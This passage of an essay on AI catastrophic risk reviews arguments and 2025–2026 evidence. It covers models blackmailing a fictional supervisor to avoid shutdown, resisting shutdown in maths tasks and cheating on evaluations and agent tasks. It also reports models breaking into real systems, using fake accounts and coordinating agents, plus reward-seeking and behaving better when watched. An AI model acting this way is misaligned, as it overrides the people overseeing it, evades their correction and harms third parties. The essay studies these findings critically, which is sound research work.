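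Mowshowitz is right about the number of goals, but their content still matters. A machine that gives enough weight to the harm of disempowering people won't disempower them to make a few more staples. A system that follows a rule against using computers without permission has a reason to turn down some kinds of power, even if more computing power would help it follow its other rules. The claim that complicated motives disappear is a prediction about training, which researchers can test by comparing models of increasing capability.

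Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei defends only the very modest claim that things could go wrong. An argument for this weaker claim is easier to accept, but it doesn't show how large the risk is. Suppose one new model in 20 has a persistent fault, one such fault in 50 is severely destructive, and developers miss one destructive fault in 10. One model in 10,000 would then reach the public with a destructive fault. If developers missed half of these faults instead, it would be one in 2,000. Amodei's argument supports trying to measure and reduce such numbers.

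### Catastrophes that need no power-seeking

Some arguments for catastrophic risk from AI don't assume that AI systems seek power. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an essay contest, estimates a 12% chance of an existential catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence if someone develops it by 2070. Half of that comes from scenarios in which people never lose control of an AI system. Carlsmith leaves such scenarios out of his total.

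Each of the following routes needs four premises of its own.

| | Deliberate misuse | Reckless pursuit of a task | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people do | Someone wants to cause mass harm | Someone assigns a task that has dangerous shortcuts | Companies and governments replace people with AI to save money or keep up with rivals |
| What AI contributes | It gives that person abilities they lacked, despite its safeguards | It gives too little weight to the harm, or misunderstands its situation | It does the work that people's influence depended on |
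| Why nobody prevents it | Defences are too weak or too slow | The harm is done before anyone steps in | Each change looks worthwhile, and nobody can easily refuse |
| Why it is a catastrophe | The attack kills or disables people on a huge scale | The harm is global and hard to reverse | People permanently lose the ability to decide their future |

**Deliberate misuse.** Amodei argues that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone who can make a deadly virus has usually spent years building a career and has a lot to lose. One exception was the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. But even Aum couldn't make a contagious weapon, and Amodei fears that AI could guide an angry person with no training through every step of making one.

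For example, suppose 1,000 people would release a deadly virus if they could, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of having the skill. The expected number of capable attackers is 0.1. If AI gives the skill to one in 10 of them, the number rises to 100, although nobody has become more malicious. The same reasoning applies to cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, which currently take a lot of skill.

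Making an AI more obedient doesn't help against an attacker, who needs one that follows instructions. Refusals, control of dangerous materials, vaccines and better computer security all help, and people can test each of them. A dictator could also use obedient systems to take over a country, but then a person would be seeking power rather than the AI.

**Reckless pursuit of a task.** Suppose a government tells an AI system to wipe out a crop pest within a month. The system releases an engineered fungus that also kills the insects that pollinate most of the world's crops. The system never tried to control anyone, and it may have stopped once the pest was gone. A misunderstanding could also lead to catastrophe. One of Amodei's examples is a model that concludes it is playing a video game where the goal is to defeat all the other players.

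The last premise is the hardest to support in this case, because most accidents are local and people can repair the damage. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination spreads but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up, while a system that seeks power would work against anyone who tried to stop it. To cause a catastrophe, an accident without power-seeking would have to be enormous from the start or spread by itself, like a fungus. So the danger from systems that don't seek power depends heavily on which tools people give them.

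**Gradual loss of influence.** *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future without a sudden takeover. Economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, buy things and fight. If AI takes over more of these roles, companies and governments will have less reason to care what people want. The changes can reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers may use their wealth to weaken the laws that protect them.

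Mowshowitz similarly expects that AI systems that only took part peacefully in the economy would soon control a growing share of its resources. None would need hostile goals or have to break the law.

The weakest step in the argument is from losing economic importance to losing influence. Retired people in many democracies do little paid work, but politicians listen closely to them because they vote. People might similarly keep their influence through votes and ownership of the companies that run the AI. We can look for early evidence by checking whether governments become less responsive to voters when they raise less of their revenue from taxes on work, and whether laws can prevent this.

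## Evidence on whether more capable models seek power

Researchers can already use existing models to test some premises in the arguments for catastrophe, namely those about how AI systems behave. These premises include Carlsmith's third, on the difficulty of building safe systems, his fourth, on unintended power-seeking, and Amodei's first three, on unintended, persistent and destructive behaviour.

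Since 2025, researchers have threatened models with shutdown, tested them at successive stages of training and counted how often they cheat. Models have also broken into real companies' computers during tests that went wrong. A model can behave in all these ways without seeking power, so we have to consider other explanations for each result.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the emails of a fictional company. From the emails, the model could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. When Anthropic ran a version of this test on models from several companies, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

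*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces parts of a report by Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do harmful things, such as blackmail or corporate espionage, when they had enough autonomy and faced obstacles to their goals. Anthropic also said it knew of no such case in real use.

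The test is relevant to Carlsmith's fourth premise because the models took a harmful step that nobody had asked for in order to keep running. But Anthropic had written a story with a threat, a deadline and a secret that could remove the threat, and had left the model few other options. A model trained on many thrillers might simply continue the story in the most predictable way.

Anthropic checked one version of this explanation by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. The model used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. If it had only been playing along with an exercise, we would expect more blackmail when it thought it was in a test. The result may mean that the model behaves better when it thinks someone is testing it, which would make good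 results in other tests less reassuring.

The blackmail rate in such a test also doesn't measure how often blackmail would happen in ordinary work. If a similar combination of threat and secret came up in one task out of 10 million, a model that attempts blackmail in 96% of such cases would do so about once in 10 million tasks.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a non-profit, began publishing shutdown tests in 2025 that involve no secrets or villains. In the fullest version, which Thorstad discusses in detail, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked 13 leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would start a script that would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

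The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they were told to finish the problems and given no instruction to accept the shutdown. Resistance appeared to rise with capability, but it also depended on the instructions. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to accept the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5, 2% for o3 and 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction made clear that the shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

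Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the remaining resistance came from unclear instructions. When they told three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to the next problem as usual, the resistance disappeared. The models also didn't resist when told that the shutdown was meant to delete them and replace them with a more capable model.

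The second result helps separate two explanations. A model that resists because it values its own survival should resist more when told that shutdown means deletion. A model that resists because it is trying to finish the problems and doesn't understand which instruction takes priority should comply once this is clearly explained. The models complied, so confusion about priorities is a better explanation than a survival drive for most of what Palisade observed.

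Thorstad accepts that the tests show resistance in some situations but denies that we can learn much from them about catastrophe. In his view, they cover a single kind of task in which nothing harmful was at stake, one of the 13 models accounted for most of the resistance, and clearer instructions reduced it. The point about stakes is strong, because a model that gives some weight to human welfare has more reason to accept a shutdown that would prevent a disaster than one that would interrupt a maths task.

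His point about Grok 4 is less reassuring, because Carlsmith's fourth premise is about what *some* deployed systems will do, and one careless developer is enough to make it true. Palisade's results also bear on the third premise. They suggest that developers who want a model to comply with shutdown can achieve this fairly easily in a simple case, but that a model that doesn't comply can still reach the market.

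### The comparison with ape language research

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) criticises the methods of research on AI "scheming", the secret pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a system's developers. It compares this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory to test. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace examined films of the chimpanzee Nim, he found that many of Nim's apparent sentences copied signs the trainers had just made.

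Some of this criticism applies to the blackmail test. Anthropic wrote that the behaviour came "not from confusion or error, but from deliberate strategic reasoning". A transcript in which a model weighs up its leverage is striking, but we would also expect one from a system that has learned to write such passages. Researchers would have to vary the situation to show that the model has a lasting goal of staying in operation.

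Rajamanoharan and Nanda's study did this for shutdown, so researchers can correct the weakness that Summerfield and colleagues identify. That weakness doesn't show that models lack such goals, but it does mean that a vivid case should change our estimates less than a comparison that could have come out either way.

### InstrumentalEval at 16 stages of training

Amodei criticises the claim that training on many tasks teaches models that power is useful. If the claim is right, signs of this might become more common as training goes on. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, looked for such signs in OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers published many intermediate versions. They used InstrumentalEval, a benchmark of 76 tasks based on the classic instrumental goals. The tasks cover avoiding shutdown, hacking, self-copying,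 hiding unwanted behaviour, deception and pretending to share people's goals. Another model scores each answer from 0 to 1, and an answer counts as "instrumental" if it scores at least 0.5.

OLMo's later training had three stages. The model first imitated good answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse ones, and finally received rewards for maths, code and other answers that a program could check.

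| Version of the model | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating good answers | 19 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of training on checkable answers | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell to less than half of where it began. Between the first version and the last, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 tasks and started giving them on three. The rate for a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters, also ended lower than it began, at 22.4% compared with 35.5%. Alparslan and colleagues found that harmful-sounding wording in some of the tasks didn't explain the pattern.

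The scores are not very reliable. A second model agreed with the first on only about 55% of the answers at the peak. The first had flagged 46% of those answers, so unrelated verdicts could have agreed up to 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 88% for the final version, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the first just as often. Answers were also limited to 1,024 tokens, so if later versions reasoned at greater length, some answers may have been cut off before they included anything that would be flagged.

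The results bear on Amodei's first premise and on the claim that he rejects. They are evidence against the view that more training with rewards always makes such behaviour more common. But they don't test that view where it is most plausible, because control over people or computers doesn't help a model solve a maths problem with a checkable answer. InstrumentalEval also only records what a model writes about a scenario, not what it does when it has tools and something to gain.

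### Models that aim at the grader

Training might instead teach models to seek high scores from their graders. Such a model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart.

Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained one further on invented documents stating that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained the other on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

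An early version broke its promise in 40% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

Later versions may instead have become more easily influenced by documents in general. Højmark and colleagues tested this in 14 sets of coding tasks, using harmless preferences such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Later versions sided with the grader more when the documents described a disagreement between the grader and someone else, but there was little change when the disagreement was between two other parties, such as users and developers. So the training seems to have made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, although the strength of the trend varied between tasks.

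Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. In OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after this training.

This is some of the best evidence for Carlsmith's third premise. A reward-seeking model looks safe in any test where it predicts that good behaviour will score highly. If developers penalise bad behaviour in response, they may only teach the model more about what graders reward. But these versions of o3 had no safety training, so their rates don't apply to the model OpenAI released.

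Reward-seeking also differs from power-seeking. A model that values approval for its own sake has a reason to accept shutdown if it thinks a grader would approve. It becomes dangerous if nobody is grading it, the grader makes mistakes, or it can get control of the grading process. A model might instead seek approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, which is closer to Bostrom's scenario. Højmark and colleagues' method can't distinguish these motives.

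*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of why such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model has 10,000 practice runs. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there has 10,000 chances to earn a reward. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, the trick has only 100 chances. A habit of working out what the grader rewards has 10,000 chances in both cases.

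A habit of acquiring resources could spread in the same way, but only if resources helped to earn rewards in many of the training environments. Developers choose those environments, so they could look for ones that reward taking more access than necessary and change them.

### Cheating and capability

Cheating is relevant to Amodei's first premise, and it gives researchers more data than blackmail or resistance to shutdown because it happens in ordinary tasks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on hacking exercises in which models had to find a hidden string of characters while following set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules.

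Every model cheated in some runs. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. With 475 runs per model, a rate of 12% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the three OpenAI models may cheat equally often. AISI found no clear tendency for cheating to rise or fall with capability, and thinks the details of training matter a great deal.

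In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The figures below come from Gray Swan and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

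| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| SpaceXAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the strongest models are at the top of this table, but they would be near the bottom if cheating followed from capability. The comparison shows that very capable models can differ enormously in their propensities, which is hard to reconcile with any argument that predicts behaviour from capability alone. It doesn't show that capability reduces cheating, since the companies also differ in how they train their models.

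*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that small-scale cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But deleting a colleague's file to finish a job faster is carelessness about other people, and an agent can be careless without wanting more control than its job requires.

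Total harm can also rise while the rate of cheating falls because, as AISI points out, a more capable model may do more damage each time it cheats. For example, a model that cheats in 10% of runs and does $10 of damage each time does an average of $1 of damage per run. If a more capable model cheats in only 1% of runs but does $1,000 of damage each time, the average is $10.

### Whether failures grow less coherent

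A system that tries to take over has to pursue the same aim through a long series of steps. If capable models' mistakes are mostly random, such attempts should be rare and easy to disrupt. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how random these mistakes are, which is relevant to Amodei's second premise, that some unintended behaviour is coherent and persistent.

They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

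error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose a model's code should pass a certain software test and does so in 70% of attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average result is 0.7, so bias² is 0.3² = 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, the total error is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, and the incoherence is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. A model that failed every time would have an incoherence of 0, because its errors would be consistent.

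Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming and questions about safety. The models' errors were more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were equally or more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

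When a test is scored pass or fail, a model's incoherence on that test, by this measure, equals its pass rate. A model that improves from 70% to 90% therefore looks more incoherent, with its incoherence rising from 0.7 to 0.9. This doesn't explain the result about long reasoning, because Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same tasks, and these had similar scores.

A more serious limit is that a consistent goal can produce inconsistent results. A model trying to gain access to something might use a different method in each run, and some of its persistence would then count as variance. The tasks also gave the models correct answers to aim for and little reason to pursue anything else, so they mostly measured mistakes rather than competing goals.

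Developers can also make models more consistent. Combining several attempts reduced incoherence, and allowing more reasoning reduced it slightly. Hägele and colleagues' results are a reason to expect many accidents, but they don't rule out a system that keeps to one course of action for a long time. Newer models have already done this in runs of 10 to 34 hours.

### Models that entered real systems

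Those runs are also relevant to Thorstad's argument that training is unlikely to produce severe misalignment. He cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who stress that language models understand morality well. He thinks this understanding makes the models much less likely to exploit a badly specified goal.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment is evidence that a model can have such understanding without acting on it. It mentions that Claude Fable 5 took part in price-fixing in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical. The assessment mainly covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic examined three of the incidents in depth.

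| Model | What it concluded about its surroundings | What happened when the evidence changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It repeatedly wrote that everything was simulated, despite strong signs that it wasn't | In reruns, it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable |
| An internal research model | It tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica | It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried on |
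| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise | In reruns with signs that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often |

Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were reckless, meaning that they kept working on the task even when this could cause harm. The simplest explanation is that the models were confused, and Anthropic had at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later decided that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, a mistake much like the one Summerfield and colleagues warn about. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

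Some of what Mythos 5 did resembles the pursuit of Bostrom's convergent means. It looked for money to pay for something it needed, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. This supports a modest form of Thorstad's Goal Pursuit, since the model sought money and access because they would help. The support is limited because the exercise was about breaking into computers, so gaining access was also the assignment.

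Catastrophic Goal Pursuit predicts more than was found in these four cases. A system that wanted control for long-term purposes would have a reason to gain more access than the exercise required, keep it afterwards and hide what it had done. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempts at concealment. Recklessness therefore explains the cases better than a plan to gain power does.

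The incidents fall far short of the severe misalignment that Thorstad doubts, and Mythos 5 did stop once it could no longer doubt that the harm was real. But Thorstad's confidence in models' moral understanding looks too optimistic, because a model that understands a limit can still persuade itself that the limit doesn't apply. The incidents support Amodei's second and third premises on a small scale, since the behaviour lasted for hours and damaged real systems.

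Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects changes in training explain the improvement, because adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. But in its rerun of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would have done in a real network.

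Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and Anthropic's usual safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs (about 21%), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to pressure a software developer. Newer models behaved better in later tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models suspecting they were being tested. Carlsmith's third premise would become less likely only if improved training was the reason.

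An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 looks less like the work of a lone reckless model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately were in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how a test would score them, as we would expect from reward-seeking. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which is difficult to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. Bales and colleagues think cooperation among many copies is one way AI systems could gain power.

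## Whether power-seeking could grow into catastrophe

Even a large group of cooperating AI agents would have to take power from people trying to stop them, and then keep it. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask instead how humanity might survive. They begin with an argument that has two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity.

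Cappelen and colleagues call an AI system "extremely powerful" if it has the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, so their second premise is that systems able to threaten humanity will destroy it. This again moves from "can" to "will", and it could easily be false. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as destruction. They don't count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people free in their private lives, which Bales would call disenfranchisement.

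### Four ways to survive

| Survival story | Premise that fails | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful | First | Progress is fast, investment is huge, and AI can help improve AI |
| Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research | First | Each country and company gains by carrying on |
| Alignment: the systems' goals keep them from destroying humanity | Second | AI systems and people may compete for resources and control |
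| Oversight: people detect and disable dangerous systems | Second | Every safety method sometimes fails |

A technical plateau would reduce the risk only if it came early. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AI systems of roughly human ability could threaten people if they ran much of the economy and many weapons, even if none was superintelligent. They also mention sceptics who doubt that scaling up language models will ever produce planning. That doubt is harder to maintain now that agents work towards a single result for many hours.

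Cappelen and colleagues think an accident might persuade people to adopt a ban, which would have to last for the thousands of years their paper considers. Small accidents are likely but not very persuasive, and an accident large enough to persuade everyone is much rarer. People would also have to blame AI in general rather than a fault that engineers could fix. Even many deaths might not lead to a ban, since cars kill more than a million people a year and have not been banned.

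This creates an awkward trade-off for safety work. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safety system and destroys humanity. They want campaigners to be ready to use an accident to secure a ban, but they don't recommend causing accidents or letting them happen.

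Survival by alignment requires only that AI systems have no reason to destroy us. They might care about nothing but obscure mathematics, or leave for space. But a company whose AI left would go back to work on one it could sell, so indifferent systems wouldn't end the danger.

Oversight has to work for a very long time. If the risk of destruction is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 3,000 years is only about 5%. A 90% chance of surviving that long would require a yearly risk of about one in 28,000. The odds are much better if safety keeps improving. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. Cappelen and colleagues reply that progress in safety will be uneven, and that each new capability may bring a dangerous period before safety methods catch up.

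Humanity is destroyed only if all four survival stories fail, so we can multiply their chances of failure, as Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his premises. If each story has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in 10,000. Cappelen and colleagues consider 90% for each story unreasonable and put the risk at 5% or more.

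Someone who sees an 80% chance of at least one of the two plateaus must be more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight would prevent catastrophe otherwise, if they are to put the total risk below 5%. That is a lot of confidence to require, though not an absurd amount. These figures can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's, which only cover the period up to 2070.

### Wanting power and wanting it enough

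Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, accepts that AI systems may have goals that conflict with ours but denies that this gives us much reason to expect destruction. Nation-states plan decades ahead, favour their own citizens and sometimes go to war, but we wouldn't infer from this alone that they will destroy humanity. We would also want a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and leaders who might use them.

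Instrumental convergence leaves open how much power an agent wants, so it doesn't establish that power-seeking would grow into catastrophe. A father needs some power to look after his children, but more power isn't always better for him. Svarc argues that Cappelen and colleagues need a much stronger premise, Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, a system's best chance of achieving everything it cares about is to pursue power even if doing so destroys humanity. This premise resembles Thorstad's Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and is equally hard to support without evidence about what systems value.

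In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne concede that AI systems may want power without wanting it strongly enough to cause extinction, just as a state that seeks power may still care a little about foreigners. They say their argument requires only that instrumental convergence lower the chance of successful alignment by a few percentage points.

A change of a few percentage points can matter. If the chance that alignment works falls from 90% to 85%, the chance that it fails rises from 10% to 15%, and the overall risk rises by half. But a premise this modest is too weak to support the original argument's conclusion that AI *will* destroy humanity.

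Cappelen and colleagues add that states are a poor comparison in one respect, because states deter one another through the serious damage each can do, and people might be unable to deter a vastly stronger system. They also suggest that the danger depends on how people treat AI, since a system has more reason to seize power if its owners constantly frustrate its goals and plan to replace it. Some models accepted deletion in the shutdown tests, which is mild evidence against this worry, but only for current systems in a simple situation.

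### Intelligence and power over the environment

The point about deterrence assumes that AI could become vastly more powerful than humanity, which doesn't follow from its being more intelligent. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, notes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals in many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin had a party, a police force and an army, and a much cleverer person without them would have been far less dangerous.

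Narayanan and Kapoor build on this distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and argue that people's power comes mostly from tools and knowledge, not biology. They see AI as another tool that can make people more powerful. Though they call AI "normal", they consider it important and compare it to electricity.

They expect AI's effects to arrive slowly even if its capabilities improve fast. Narayanan's slides of the same title trace the path from a new method to a product, then to early users, and finally to organisations that change how they work. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

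Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement wouldn't remove these limits, because many of them lie outside the AI. An AI that rewrites its own code still has to wait for the results of a drug trial. They also believe that people can control advanced AI through measures such as auditing and monitoring, without first solving alignment, and that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies that the keenest adopters will set the pace of adoption, even if hospitals are cautious. In one survey, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for institutional approval. The group cares most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can use its own model for research without anyone's permission. The group accepts that control measures are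 valuable while AI is close to human level. But it compares relying on them against a superintelligence to relying on a good password against a national intelligence agency.

A second reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies.

In recent incidents, models broke into real companies' systems during tests, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". A working barrier to the internet, the kind of outside limit they have in mind, would have kept the models out of other people's computers in the four cases that Anthropic assessed.

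Slow adoption of AI protects against some ways of gaining power more than others. An AI wouldn't need a bank to have adopted it in order to break in. To govern a country, though, it would need people or machines to carry out its orders, and this would be easier if it already managed the factories and power stations.

### Whether AI could improve itself rapidly

If AI systems that do AI research built better successors, which built better ones still, society might have very little time to respond. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad doubts that this would produce explosive growth. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field matures. For example, doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also expects growth to run into physical limits on computing and into bottlenecks, since the slowest part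 of a process limits the whole.

Whether he is right depends on how much each round of work speeds up AI research and how much more research the next round requires. Suppose each round doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months. If each round requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, the second takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months and the third 6.75. The rounds keep getting shorter, and in the model infinitely many fit into four years. If each round requires three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress slows even though AI does all the work.

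Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. They think AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, which may make them unusually bad at finding new approaches. For decades, most researchers neglected neural networks, the technology behind today's systems. If AI systems copied this habit, they could produce a lot of research without making much progress.

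Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies as long as people have to do part of the work. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people took as long as ever to do the other half, research would go only twice as fast. If AI did 90% of the work, research would go 10 times as fast.

In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to become vastly more capable as a result. The group points out that AI companies already use their latest models in their own work. It accepts that researchers may crowd around the same ideas and that AI's share of the research will grow gradually, but gradual growth can still be very fast.

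The two sides also disagree about how much experience AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how fast companies could collect experience on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so an AI that learned as efficiently as people do would need far less experience. But efficient learning wouldn't speed up an experiment that takes a fixed time, such as a five-year study of how a new material ages.

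Narayanan and Kapoor allow that self-improvement might speed up work on AI methods without limit. They think society's main protection would then be the limits outside the system.

### Hacking as evidence of means

Hacking is the clearest example of an ability that could help an AI gain power, and testers have measured it closely. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations so they could secure their software, and described the model as a leap in hacking skill. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two separate skills, finding flaws in software and writing exploits, which use those flaws to make the software misbehave.

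The jump in the ability to write exploits was real. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploit writing, into a single index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide margin of error of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter than in finding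 flaws.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tested whether the model could carry out a whole attack, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year). By February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months (about 5.9-fold a year). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though nobody yet knows whether that was a single jump.

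### From breaking in to lasting control

These results make it more likely that AI will have some of the means to take power. A system that wanted lasting control over humanity would still have to:

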